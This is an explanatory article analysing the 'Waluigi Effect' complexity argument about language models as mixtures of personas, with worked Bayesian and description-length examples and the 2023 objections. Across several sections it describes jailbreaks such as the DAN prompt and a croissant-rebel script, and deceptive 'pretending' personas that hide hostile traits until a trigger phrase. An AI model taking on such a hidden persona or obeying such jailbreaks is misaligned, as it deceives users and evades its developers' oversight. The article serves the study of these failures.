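# The Waluigi complexity argument: why a persona's inverse is said to cost few bits

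## Language models as mixtures of characters, and how description length is counted

The Waluigi complexity argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published on the online forum LessWrong, Cleo Nardo (2023) argued that once someone has steered a model to a well-specified character, it takes very little further information to specify that character's opposite. Nardo called the wanted character a Luigi and its opposite a Waluigi, after the Nintendo hero and his rival. The argument treats a language model as a weighted mixture of characters, an idea from recent work on language models, and uses a measure from 1960s mathematics to count the bits needed to specify a character.

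### From predicting text to playing a character

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write this as a conditional distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁…wₙ), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. To produce text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

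Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its parameters to reduce its prediction error on a vast body of mostly human-written text. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) explains that minimising this error pulls the model's distribution toward that of the training text. With enough data and training, the model gives a continuation roughly the probability with which human writers would have produced it. The objective doesn't reward truth or good manners. Asked what colour angers a bull, a perfect predictor of internet text would tend to answer "red", because that is what people write.

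Prompting changes the model's input text but not its parameters. If the text describes a well-informed assistant and then asks a question, a good answer becomes a more likely continuation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the parameters. In Nardo's outline, people chat with the model and score its replies, a separate "reward predictor" learns to predict their scores, and developers then train the language model toward replies that the predictor scores highly.

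Language models learn to simulate characters because so much of their training text is written by or about people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. Predicting how the story continues requires some model of what Linda knows and what David wants. The paper uses the word "persona" for a character that a language model can simulate in this way, and Nardo uses "simulacrum".

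### The mixture formula

Usually the text so far does not settle who is speaking. A few lines of an online chat could come from a patient clerk or an irritable one, and a good predictor has to allow for both. On the simulator view, which Shanahan and colleagues credit to the pseudonymous writer Janus, the model's prediction is a weighted sum of the predictions that would suit each persona:

P(next token | text) = Σᵢ wᵢ · P(next token | text, persona i)

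Each weight wᵢ is proportional to P(persona i) · P(text | persona i). The first factor is the prior, the persona's weight before any text. The second is the likelihood, the probability that this persona would have produced the text so far. Dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, which Kang and colleagues write as an integral over possible speakers.

Suppose there are only two personas, a polite clerk with prior 0.9 and a rude clerk with prior 0.1. The clerk in the text then gives a curt reply that the polite clerk would give 2% of the time and the rude clerk 20% of the time. Multiplying each prior by the chance of that reply gives 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.020, so the weights become 0.018/0.038 ≈ 0.47 and 0.020/0.038 ≈ 0.53. If the chance of an outright insult in the next reply is 0.1% from the polite clerk and 10% from the rude one, the mixture's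 chance of an insult rises from about 1.1% before the curt reply to about 5.3% after it.

| Text so far | Weight of polite clerk | Weight of rude clerk | Chance of an insult next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.1% |
| One curt reply | 0.47 | 0.53 | 5.3% |
| Two curt replies | 0.08 | 0.92 | 9.2% |

A reply that both clerks would give equally often leaves the weights exactly where they were, however many times it occurs.

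Nardo incorrectly describes the combined output as a linear interpolation of the personas' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. A Bayesian mixture averages the probabilities themselves, which can give a very different result. For example, two equally weighted personas might choose between two words, with one using the first word half the time and the other using it once in 10,000 times. Averaging probabilities gives the first word a 25% chance, while averaging logits gives it about 1%. Under logit averaging, a persona that almost never uses a word can therefore make it rare in the combined output even if the other persona uses it often. The claim that a minority persona remains visible in the output depends on averaging probabilities.

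Writers on this subject call the mixture a superposition. Shanahan and colleagues define this as a distribution over all the simulacra consistent with the text, and say they take no position on whether a network represents those simulacra internally. They illustrate it with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that says it has thought of an object has not fixed on one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Nardo calls the weights in the mixture "amplitudes", but they are ordinary probabilities and never cancel one another out as quantum amplitudes can. The term also has a separate meaning in interpretability research, where it refers to packing many features into fewer neurons.

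### How well the formula describes real models

The formula is an idealisation, but researchers have tested parts of it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with two hypotheses, a target persona and everything else. The researchers showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, up to 128 questions of the form "would you say this?", each with the answer that the persona, such as a narcissist, would give. They then measured how often the model's own next answer matched the persona. Their fitted formula predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98, averaged over five sets of questions, though they had to amend it because each further example counted for less than the one before. They also fitted the prior, so the close match supports the shape of the updating but is little evidence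 of what a model's priors are.

Two papers from 2026 find similar movement with other methods. One experiment in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measured a model's surprise at each token of text written in character, when the prompt had not mentioned the character. Surprise began high and fell over several dozen tokens toward the level seen with a matching prompt. This would be expected if the weights were shifting to the right persona, though the paper calls this Bayesian reading speculative. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) expressed a model's internal state as a combination of three persona vectors. After enough statements from one persona, the coefficient on that persona's vector reached 0.96 on average. The same paper acknowledges that nobody knows a pretrained model's true prior over personas, so the updating can't be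 checked against an exact answer. This is a difficulty for a complexity argument because such an argument is mostly about priors.

Researchers also disagree about whether the mixture description still holds after later training. Kang and colleagues compared open models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The pretrained versions predicted human replies about as well as their own output, while the tuned versions predicted their own output far better. Kang and colleagues conclude that in a tuned model the speaker's personality hardly depends on the text any more, and that the simple mixture description no longer holds. Marks and colleagues think the overall picture still holds after post-training, which mainly refines one persona, the Assistant, although they are unsure how complete that account is. The results of Bigelow and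 colleagues somewhat favour the second view, because a run of examples still moved their tuned models from one persona to another, but yes-or-no questionnaires are a narrow test. The formula is best supported for pretrained models, though Nardo also applies it to chatbots after RLHF.

### Counting bits with programs

Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information it takes to specify a single object, written as a string of 0s and 1s. In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) define the complexity K(x) of a string x as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then halts. A string of 10,000 ones has a very low K because a short loop can print it.

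A string that records 1,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no such shortcut, because there are far more strings than short programs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 1,024 can have a program that short. A program that simply contains the string and prints it takes 1,000 bits plus a little overhead, so K is about 1,000 for nearly all such strings.

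Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input, not counting the length of y. Let y be the record of 1,000 coin tosses, and let x be its complement, with every 0 changed to 1 and every 1 to 0. On its own, x is as patternless as y, so K(x) is also about 1,000 bits. Given y, the program only needs to flip every bit, and the instruction to do so is the same length whether the strings have a thousand bits or a million. Describing both strings therefore takes barely more bits than describing either one alone. If x were instead the record of 1,000 new tosses, knowing y would not shorten its description, and x would require about another 1,000 bits.

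A complete reversal has a short description because one rule covers every position. If x instead differs from y in only 100 of 1,000 positions, scattered at random, the program has to list those positions. There are about 2⁴⁶⁴ ways to choose them, so the list takes around 464 bits. A complete reversal therefore takes far fewer bits to specify than this partial one, even though the partly changed string looks much more like the original.

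Description length depends on the programming language, but only by a limited amount. The invariance theorem states that for any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant C such that the two values of K(x) differ by at most C for every x. To prove this, take the shortest Java program that prints x and put in front of it a translator, written in LISP, that runs Java programs. The result is a LISP program for x that is longer only by the length of the translator, which does not depend on x. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it can outweigh everything else for short ones, and Grünwald and Vitányi remark that a statement of the form "K(a) = b" for one particular object is "not very meaningful". The length of "flip every bit" is a small constant in any ordinary language but could be large in a contrived one, a gap that Nardo's critics later used. No program can calculate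 K for every string, so the matter can't be settled by simply computing the true value.

### Counting bits with probabilities

The older way of counting bits, due to Claude Shannon, starts from probabilities. An outcome of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Suppose four outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A sender can report them with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, so the most common outcome takes one bit and each of the two rarest takes three. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can read a run of them without gaps. That condition also limits how many short codewords there can be. Once 0 is a codeword, no other codeword can start with 0, which rules out half of all bit sequences. In general, a codeword of length L uses up a share 2⁻ᴸ. A good code gives each outcome a share equal to its probability, so 2⁻ᴸ = p and L = −log₂ p. When that is not a whole number,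 rounding up adds less than one bit.

The two ways of counting can differ by any number of bits. In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) describe a source that can send only two messages. Learning which one it sent gives at most one bit of information on average, yet both messages can have arbitrarily high Kolmogorov complexity. This is because Shannon's measure assumes the possible messages are already known, while Kolmogorov's includes all the bits needed to describe the message from scratch.

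Program length and improbability agree, up to a constant, when the probabilities are universal ones. The universal probability of x is the chance that a computer prints x when given random bits as its program. A central theorem in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) is that K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, equals minus the logarithm of this probability, up to a constant. Every program that prints x adds to the probability, so two 17-bit programs contribute as much as one 16-bit program. A LessWrong post, *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, proposes defining complexity by this sum over programs, though a later note accepts that for strings the change never amounts to more than a constant. A language model's prior over personas comes from its training text, architecture and training method, and no theorem guarantees that it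 matches the universal distribution.

In a mixture of personas, only the probability count connects directly to behaviour. The rude clerk, with a prior of 0.1, takes 3.3 bits to specify. A curt reply, ten times likelier from the rude clerk than from the polite one, shifts the odds towards the rude clerk by log₂ 10, which is also 3.3 bits. A persona with a prior of one in a million takes about 20 bits, and six replies, each ten times likelier from that persona than from the rest of the mixture, would bring it to even odds. Conditional description lengths work the same way. An outcome with a probability of 1/8 given another takes three more bits once the other is specified, however improbable the other was.

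## The argument of March 2023: traits are complex, valences are simple

### Where the name came from

In February 2023, people on Twitter were trying to explain why chatbots sometimes did the opposite of what their makers wanted. Microsoft's new Bing Chat, also known as Sydney, had turned rude and hostile in some conversations. ChatGPT users were sharing a prompt called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which got the chatbot to play a rebel who ignored OpenAI's rules.

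Janus, who posts as @repligate, suggested on 8 February that ChatGPT's restrictions naturally evoke a character like DAN. Janus described this with the psychiatrist Carl Jung's word "enantiodromia", which refers to the way a one-sided tendency calls up its opposite. *Waluigi Effect (Artificial Intelligence)*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, traces the earliest known use of the name "Waluigi Effect" to the Twitter user @kartographien on 20 February. Janus took up the phrase later that day and is often credited with coining it, but a profile page titled *Janus* lists this as a misattribution.

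*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* followed on 3 March. The effect, as Nardo states it, is that after you train a language model to have some desirable property P, it becomes easier to get the chatbot to show the exact opposite of P. Nardo uses "train" loosely, since the main example only uses a prompt. Because the claim is that this becomes "easier", making a polite chatbot rude doesn't confirm it. The same user could perhaps have made the untrained model rude with even less trouble. The LessWrong wiki entry leaves out the comparison and defines the effect as the ease of prompting a chatbot to switch to a diametrically opposite personality, which is a weaker claim and much easier to confirm.

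### Three explanations and a list of traits

Nardo gives three explanations and calls them one explanation expressed in three ways. One is that rules tend to appear in text near people breaking them. If a forum has a rule against discussing pink elephants, a reader will expect more discussion of pink elephants there than elsewhere, and a good text predictor will assign it a higher probability. Another is that stories pair heroes with villains who invert them. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs and want a family, while Cruella De Vil hates dogs and wants fur.

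The remaining argument, headed "Traits are complex, valences are simple", is the complexity argument. It treats a persona as a list of traits, each with a numerical valence. The valence's sign shows whether the persona has the trait or its reverse, and its size shows how strongly. The middle column below is Nardo's illustrative profile of ChatGPT, and the last column flips every sign.

| Trait | ChatGPT | Every sign flipped |
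|---|---|---|
| Polite | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Politically liberal | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Racist | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Smart | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Deceitful | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The flipped character is rude, somewhat conservative, racist, a bit slow and slightly deceitful. Someone who didn't know what "polite" or "racist" meant could have written the last column by copying the middle one and reversing the signs. Writing a program that specifies politeness from scratch would be far harder.

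Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A persona is a list of trait-valence pairs.
2. Nearly all of a persona's Kolmogorov complexity lies in its traits. Each valence is a single number, or maybe a single bit.
3. Because Luigi is so complex, getting a model to simulate him takes a lot of "optimisation pressure", which has to come from prompting, fine-tuning, RLHF or something else.
4. Waluigi has Luigi's traits with the signs changed, so K(Waluigi | Luigi) is much smaller than K(Waluigi).
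5. Therefore, once someone has summoned Luigi, summoning Waluigi is much easier than it would have been from scratch.

*thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a follow-up posted on LessWrong in September 2023, points out that this conclusion is stronger than Nardo's statement of the effect. Nardo claims only that the opposite becomes easier to elicit, while the formula implies that it becomes much easier.

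### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a persona has ten traits, that each trait takes 40 bits to define, and that each valence is a sign, which takes one bit. Luigi then takes 10 × 40 + 10 = 410 bits, and Waluigi on his own also takes 410. But a program that is given Luigi as input already has all ten trait definitions and only needs to set the signs, which takes at most about 10 bits. Describing both characters therefore takes about 420 bits, while two unrelated characters of the same size would take 820.

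Those 10 bits are enough to pick out any of the 1,024 personas built from Luigi's ten traits, including one that keeps his intelligence and flips everything else. As with the record of coin tosses, a complete reversal of a long list takes fewer bits to describe than most partial ones. Using finer valences changes little. With 8 bits per valence, each persona takes 480 bits on its own, but the inverse reuses Luigi's strengths and still needs at most 10 bits for the signs.

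The argument depends heavily on premise 2, though. If a trait took only 2 bits to define, Waluigi would take 30 bits alone and up to 10 given Luigi. Defining Luigi first would still reduce Waluigi's complexity, but hardly by "much".

Going through Luigi makes Waluigi easier to reach only if the developer has already supplied the 410 bits that specify Luigi, which leaves 10 to add. Someone starting with nothing would need 420 bits to go through Luigi, compared with 410 to specify Waluigi directly. Nardo jokes that if you're very lucky, OpenAI will have done the hard work for you.

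*thoughts on the waluigi effect* adds a step that the formula leaves out. Before specifying the opposite of P, a user of a trained chatbot may have to jailbreak it, that is, get past the training that holds it to P. In the example, if jailbreaking took the equivalent of 50 bits, the user would need 60 bits in total, still far fewer than with an untrained model. If jailbreaking took more than 400 bits, the user would need fewer bits by starting again with an untrained model. Comparing K(Waluigi | Luigi) with K(Waluigi) doesn't show how many bits jailbreaking takes.

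### Semiotic complexity

Premise 3 does not match premises 2 and 4, which are about the length of programs. It is about the effort of steering a model, which depends on the persona's prior probability.

Nardo saw this. A note below the argument in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* concedes that what happens inside a language model probably has less to do with Kolmogorov complexity than with "semiotic complexity". The semiotic complexity of a persona x is

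S(x) = −log₂ P(x),

where P(x) is the model's prior probability for x. This is Shannon's count of bits, applied to personas. *thoughts on the waluigi effect* gives a good reason to prefer it. Kolmogorov complexity charges the full price of defining a concept like "kind" from nothing, but a pretrained model has already learned what the word means. (That discount applies to the traits, which are supposed to be the expensive part, and critics made use of this.)

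With the new measure, the claim becomes S(Waluigi | Luigi) ≪ S(Waluigi). In K(x|y), the program receives y as input. But the personas in a mixture are rival hypotheses about who is speaking, so the probability that the speaker is Waluigi, given that the speaker is Luigi, would be zero. The sensible reading of S(Waluigi | Luigi), and the one in *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, uses the probability of Waluigi after someone has summoned Luigi by prompting or training. On this reading, the inequality is an empirical claim about how a model's weights change, and reasoning about signs alone cannot establish it.

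This reading also makes some sense of Nardo's remark that the three explanations are one. If forum rules appear alongside rule-breakers and heroes alongside villains, then describing Luigi makes a Waluigi more probable, which is what a low S(Waluigi | Luigi) means. Under Kolmogorov complexity the explanations are separate, since "flip every sign" would be just as short an instruction if nobody had ever written a villain.

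Nardo acknowledged in a note that the formal connection between Kolmogorov complexity and semiotic complexity was unfinished. When a commenter objected that Kolmogorov complexity was "basically a fake framework" here, Nardo agreed that the correct explanation has to use semiotic complexity and that a step was missing. Nardo still expected the two measures to agree up to a constant, because storytelling is Turing-complete (stories can in principle describe any computation), and thought the constant was unlikely to spoil the explanation.

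The hope is that anything with a short program also has a high probability. The coding theorem from the previous section, which equates program length with negative log probability up to a constant, proves this for the universal prior but not for a trained model's prior. Even if a story can express something, people may rarely write it.

For example, an English sentence with its letters reversed has a very low conditional Kolmogorov complexity given the original, because one short rule produces it. But people almost never follow a sentence with the same sentence spelled backwards, so an accurate predictor of human text would give that continuation a very low probability. Whether character inversion is more like a common plot device or more like backwards spelling depends on the training text and the model.

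One inequality does hold for a trained model. Anyone who has the model can encode a persona in about S(x) bits, using short codewords for probable personas. A program containing both the model and the codeword can therefore print x, which gives

K(x) ≤ S(x) + K(model) + a constant.

This shows that a high probability implies a short description, but Nardo's argument needs the converse. K(model) could also run to billions of bits for a large network, far more than the 410 bits of a persona.

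### The croissant-hating chatbot

Nardo's running example is a prompt in which Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one. Bob agrees that croissants are terrible, adds "Boo France", and says a full English is the only breakfast for a patriot like him. The user's question comes next, and the model answers as Bob.

If a novel opened with this dialogue, Nardo would guess that it was a dystopia in which Bob secretly loves croissants, is lying to the breakfast police, and will lead the uprising by the end of the book. But Bob might also sincerely hate croissants, as a character in a romantic comedy or an advert. The dialogue fits both readings, so the model's prediction mixes the two.

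The argument conflates two different claims. The first is that a short prompt is enough to produce the inverse. If someone adds a line saying that Bob has changed his mind and now adores croissants, the next reply will probably come from an open Waluigi, one who shows his opposite traits from the start. The line can be short because the dialogue has already established who Bob is and what he cares about. A small K(Waluigi | Luigi) supports this claim, or at least shows that a short instruction exists, though someone still has to supply it.

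The other claim is that the inverse is *already present*, with real weight in the mixture before anyone adds a word. The natural candidate is a pretending inverse, who behaves like Luigi until he has occasion to stop. LessWrong's wiki entry includes the pretence in its definition of the Waluigi, which is "currently hiding its true nature". Describing a pretending inverse takes more than flipping the signs of Luigi's traits, because the description must also include the pretence and perhaps what would end it.

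Some made-up numbers show how far apart the claims are. Suppose one character in 10,000 has strong views on croissants. Of these, 90% sincerely hate them, 9% openly love them, and 1% love them while pretending to hate them. Haters and pretenders would both give Bob's replies half the time, open lovers would one time in 1,000, and nobody else ever would. Bayes' rule then gives the following.

| Who Bob is | Bits before the dialogue | Bits after it | Weight after it |
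|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere hater (Luigi) | 13.4 | 0.02 | 98.9% |
| Secret lover (pretending inverse) | 19.9 | 6.5 | 1.1% |
| Open lover (open inverse) | 16.8 | 12.3 | 0.02% |

Both kinds of croissant-lover now take fewer bits to specify, as Nardo's formula predicts, because the dialogue has already narrowed the candidates to the rare characters who care about croissants at all. That trait is the part of the description that takes many bits. Yet the Bob who sincerely hates croissants has almost all of the weight. His replies are strong evidence against an open lover, but they leave the ratio of sincere haters to secret lovers at 90 to 1, where it started.

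Whether the secret lover has significant weight depends on that starting ratio. If secret lovers were a third as common as sincere haters, they would have about 25% of the weight after the dialogue, and Nardo's worry would be serious. The ratio comes from how often writers turn a character like Bob into a secret rebel, which is the subject of the explanations about rules and stories. Sign-flipping can make the inverse easy to reach, but I see nothing in that argument that determines the ratio.

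Nardo still holds the stronger claim. Nardo argues that the chatbot is a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved characters from the start, not a well-behaved character whom the user tricks into misbehaving. The user jailbreaks it by talking to it the way people in fiction talk to the bad character, for instance by telling Bob that the rebellion has come to free him. Nardo wrote a jailbreak along these lines and took its success as good evidence for the theory. But the jailbreak would also have worked on a chatbot with no hidden rebel in the mixture, if the model just followed the new script. A better test would be to sample many replies to the croissant dialogue with no push from the user. If a secret croissant lover reveals himself in one out of ten of his replies, the weights in the table imply that about one in 900 sampled replies would reveal him.

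## The objections of 2023: which code, which opposite, and whether both characters are present

### Which code

On 6 March 2023, three days after Nardo published *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope objected to its use of Kolmogorov complexity in a comment on the post. Pope wrote that description length always depends on a coding scheme, and that here the language model supplies the scheme, with tokens as its codewords. In that code, traits don't take much more space than valences.

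Pope's example was Captain Picard, the upright starship commander of *Star Trek*. A prompt that announces a conversation with Picard takes four tokens, two for the conversation and two for Picard. Adding "Evil" makes five, so the reversal is a fifth of the prompt, or a third of the part that describes the character. A prompt for a Picard who is secretly an infiltrator from the Romulans, a hostile empire, takes 17 tokens, and Pope thought that arguably more of these described valence than traits.

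The invariance theorem does not rule out this objection, because its constant can be larger than everything else in a description as short as a character's. For a model trained on *Star Trek* scripts, a name is enough to specify Picard.

Pope's two-to-one ratio counts tokens, but tokens differ in how many bits they take. By Shannon's measure, a word with probability 1/500 takes about 9 bits, and a word that almost always comes next takes close to none. Suppose that "Evil" has probability 1/500, that "Captain" has probability 1/2,000, and that "Picard" follows "Captain" one time in 50. The name then takes about 17 bits and "Evil" takes 9. The ratio roughly holds in bits with these made-up probabilities, but other words could make it much higher or lower.

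On these figures, evil Picard takes 26 bits to specify from scratch and 9 once Picard is in place, a much smaller saving than the drop from 410 bits to 10 in the earlier example. Pope's prompts therefore support Nardo's claim that K(Waluigi | Luigi) is small, since a single word of few bits turns a hero into a villain. But if the hero also took few bits, the prompts weaken his claim that traits hold nearly all of the complexity, and the villain is only somewhat easier to specify once the hero is in place, not "much easier".

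### Which opposite

The word "evil" reverses Picard's morals but leaves most of him alone, so Evil Picard still commands a starship and speaks in full sentences. Nardo's rule flips the sign of every trait, including "smart", which is why the flipped ChatGPT came out a bit slow and only slightly deceitful. That character would be bad at the role that worries Nardo most, a Waluigi who passes for Luigi through a long conversation. The role requires Luigi's intelligence without his goodwill, and far more skill at lying than the flipped profile allows.

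A selective reversal takes more bits than a complete one, but not many by the standards of Nardo's argument. Choosing one trait out of ten to leave alone takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Choosing which 20 traits out of 100 to leave alone takes about 69 bits, against 4,000 bits for defining the traits themselves at 40 bits each. So the inequality still holds for the clever villain, but it holds equally for Luigi's other partial reversals. The same 69 bits could specify any of 5 × 10²⁰ characters, many of them harmless, and a Luigi with just one trait reversed takes under 7 bits. Needing few extra bits once Luigi is defined therefore can't explain why a model would produce the villain and not one of these others.

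The usual examples of the effect are narrow reversals. The LessWrong wiki entry *Waluigi Effect* describes a croissant-lover who turns out to hate croissants, a hero who turns out to be a villain and a liberal who turns out to be a conservative. One commenter on Nardo's post said that even DAN was only ChatGPT with less filtering, and was still friendly and informative.

In the September 2023 follow-up, a writer posting as fibonaccho doubts that "exact opposite" means anything for most traits. The opposite of a Christian preacher might be a Satanist preacher, an atheist, a nihilist or a scientist, depending on which quality one reverses. Gandalf's opposite could be Saruman or Sauron. Some behaviours have no opposite. For a chatbot told to answer every message with "plant :3", the best fibonaccho could offer was a chatbot that doesn't answer that way. Fibonaccho proposes replacing "exact"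 with "intuitive" in Nardo's definition.

Having several opposites adds little to the bit count, since picking one of four takes only two bits, but it makes the theory less useful. A developer who trains a preacher and wants to know what to guard against gets four answers. For the plant chatbot, the answer is every other way of behaving, which is not a character.

A character's opposite can also be as bad as the character itself. Some commenters proposed using the effect by training a model to be a villain and then prompting it to flip to the opposite character. Seb Farquhar's counterexample was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Its opposite would presumably be a paperclip minimiser, and an AI that would do anything to get rid of paperclips is no safer.

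A further objection from fibonaccho is that the effect shouldn't appear for traits a model already knows well. A pretrained model can play a kind or an unkind character on request, so asking for kindness first shouldn't make unkindness any easier to get. On this view, the Waluigi Effect begins only after a minimum amount of work on Luigi, which depends on the trait, the training data and the model.

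For prompts, a short calculation makes this precise. The prior probability of a persona can't be lower than the probability of some prompt multiplied by the persona's probability given that prompt, because the prompt is only one of the settings in which the persona could appear. Taking logarithms gives

S(Waluigi) ≤ (bits in the prompt) + S(Waluigi | prompt).

A prompt that takes 9 bits to specify can therefore shorten Waluigi's description by at most 9 bits. The large reductions in Nardo's argument are possible only if Luigi himself takes many bits to specify. An anti-croissant patriot with a grudge against France might take enough bits, but "a kind person" doesn't.

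The follow-up also separates how much weight the inverses have from how exact they are. Flipping signs implies that the two characters are equally extreme, so a more virtuous Luigi should come with a more vicious Waluigi. To test this against stories, fibonaccho rated a few out of ten for good and evil. *The Lord of the Rings* got ten for both, but *Game of Thrones* got two for good and eight for evil, and many children's stories got seven for good and one for evil. These ratings are one reader's impressions, and they suggest no fixed relation between the two scores.

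### Whether both characters are present

Nardo's stronger claim was that a model steered to Luigi already contains Waluigi, with real weight, before anyone asks for him. The mixture formula shows what this would require. Dividing Waluigi's weight by Luigi's gives

weight of Waluigi / weight of Luigi = [P(Waluigi) / P(Luigi)] × [P(text | Waluigi) / P(text | Luigi)].

The right-hand side contains two priors and two likelihoods. K(Waluigi | Luigi) doesn't appear in it.

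The conditional complexity K(Waluigi | Luigi) can affect the priors if they favor shorter programs. A program that builds Luigi and then edits him is also a program for Waluigi, so K(Waluigi) can exceed K(Luigi) by at most slightly more than K(Waluigi | Luigi). Under the universal prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so an edit of 10 bits would leave Waluigi with at least about a thousandth of Luigi's prior weight, ignoring constants. This is the best case for the complexity argument, and it depends on a prior that no trained model is known to have.

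As with Bob and the croissants, Luigi-like replies are unlikely from an open inverse, so they count heavily against it, but they hardly count against one that pretends to be Luigi. The pretence does need extra description, though. Pope's secret Romulan took 12 more tokens than evil Picard. A shorter prompt could probably have worked, but it would almost certainly still have needed some extra tokens.

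Suppose that it takes 3 bits to reverse Luigi and another 7 to make the inverse pretend, and that an inverse who doesn't pretend gives a polite reply one time in ten. The table shows each character's weight relative to Luigi's.

| Character | At the start | After 10 polite replies | After 100 polite replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open inverse | 1 in 8 | 1 in 80 billion | practically zero |
| Pretender who slips once in 100 replies | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,132 | about 1 in 2,800 |
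| Pretender who waits for a signal | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |

Only the pretender who waits for a signal keeps all of his weight, because he never misbehaves before it comes. In the comments, Nardo settled on something like this picture, with many deceptive Waluigis who each respond to a different trigger phrase. If the 1 in 1,024 is split among a thousand pretenders with equally likely triggers, any one phrase triggers a pretender with about a millionth of Luigi's weight. A phrase typical of conversations with secret rebels would trigger one with far more weight, because the phrase would also be evidence that the speaker is a secret rebel.

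Nardo's other two explanations, about rules and stories, could supply the missing prior. A secret villain takes a long description in an ordinary programming language, but fiction has so many of them that a model may need only a short one. LessWrong's entry lists the trope "Evil All Along" as one cause of the effect. But the argument needs stories in which a single character hides his true nature, and many of Nardo's examples aren't like that. Cruella De Vil is a separate character from Roger and Anita, and the people who discuss pink elephants on a forum need not be the moderators who banned the subject. Such examples make it more likely that a Waluigi appears somewhere in the text, but not that he is the character who has been talking like Luigi. The reading of Bob as a secret rebel does fit the argument, but nobody in the 2023 discussion counted how common such stories are.

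One commenter pointed out that authors also tend to plant clues before a twist. If most fictional pretenders drop hints, then a long stretch of dialogue without any hints makes a secret villain less likely, much as it does for the pretender in the table who slips.

A deeper difficulty with asking whether Waluigi is present is that a model's predictions can be split into characters in more than one way. Nardo raised this in a second post, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, on 20 March 2023. Suppose a prompt describes someone tossing a coin 100 times, and the model gives most of its probability to ordinary mixed sequences but an unusual amount to all heads and all tails. This could be described as a mixture of a fair coin and two rigged ones, a single strange coin that is fair about 90% of the time, or an enormous collection of fixed sequences. All three descriptions give the same predictions.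 Likewise, "a sincere Bob and a 1% secret rebel" and "one Bob with a 1% chance of rebelling" can describe exactly the same model. Nardo conceded that without a rule for choosing a split, the mixture theory is ill-defined, trivial or arbitrary, and hoped to find such a rule in the structure of trained models. The chance of a bad reply is the same under every split, so it is the safer quantity to argue about.

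### Does the mixture collapse to Waluigi?

Nardo's original post went further and conjectured that Waluigis are "attractor states", so that a long enough conversation will end in one. Nardo reasoned that a Waluigi can imitate Luigi, so any reply that is likely from Luigi is also plausible from Waluigi, and no single reply can rule Waluigi out. But Waluigi is also likely to do some things that Luigi almost never would, such as declare a love of croissants, and one such reply would rule out Luigi for good. If every step carries some chance of such a reply, one must come eventually.

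Commenters found the mistake quickly. In their simplest example, Luigi always prints A, Waluigi prints A or B with equal probability, and each starts with half the weight. Every A doubles the odds in Luigi's favour, so the chance of a B keeps falling.

| As printed so far, with no B | Weight of Waluigi | Chance that the next token is B | Chance, from the start, of a B by this point |
|---|---|---|---|
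| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% | 25% |
| 5 | 3% | 1.5% | 48.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 49.95% |

As the conversation gets longer, the chance of having seen a B approaches 50% but never exceeds it. A commenter named van Merwijk reached the same limit with a similar pair of programs and explained why. Drawing one token at a time from a mixture, and updating the weights after each, gives the same distribution of texts as choosing one character at the start and keeping to him throughout, so the share of conversations in which Waluigi appears can't exceed his initial weight. The weights do sometimes jump suddenly towards Waluigi, but small, frequent steps towards Luigi exactly balance those jumps on average. A quantity with this property is called a martingale.

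Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, defended the conjecture by arguing that language models have limited memory. A model's context window holds only a fixed number of recent tokens, so old evidence for Luigi eventually drops out. One commenter gave an example with a window of ten tokens and a Waluigi who prints only B after his first B. Ten As are the most evidence for Luigi that the window can hold, so Waluigi's weight never falls below 1/1025. The next token therefore has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of being B, which makes a B certain in the long run. After that, the window always contains a B.

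Nardo accepted both points, called the original argument "sloppy" and rested the conjecture on the finite window. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* contains a toy model with a finite window and three tokens, one friendly, one unfriendly and one for padding. In the long run, the window fills with unfriendly tokens, whatever it held at first.

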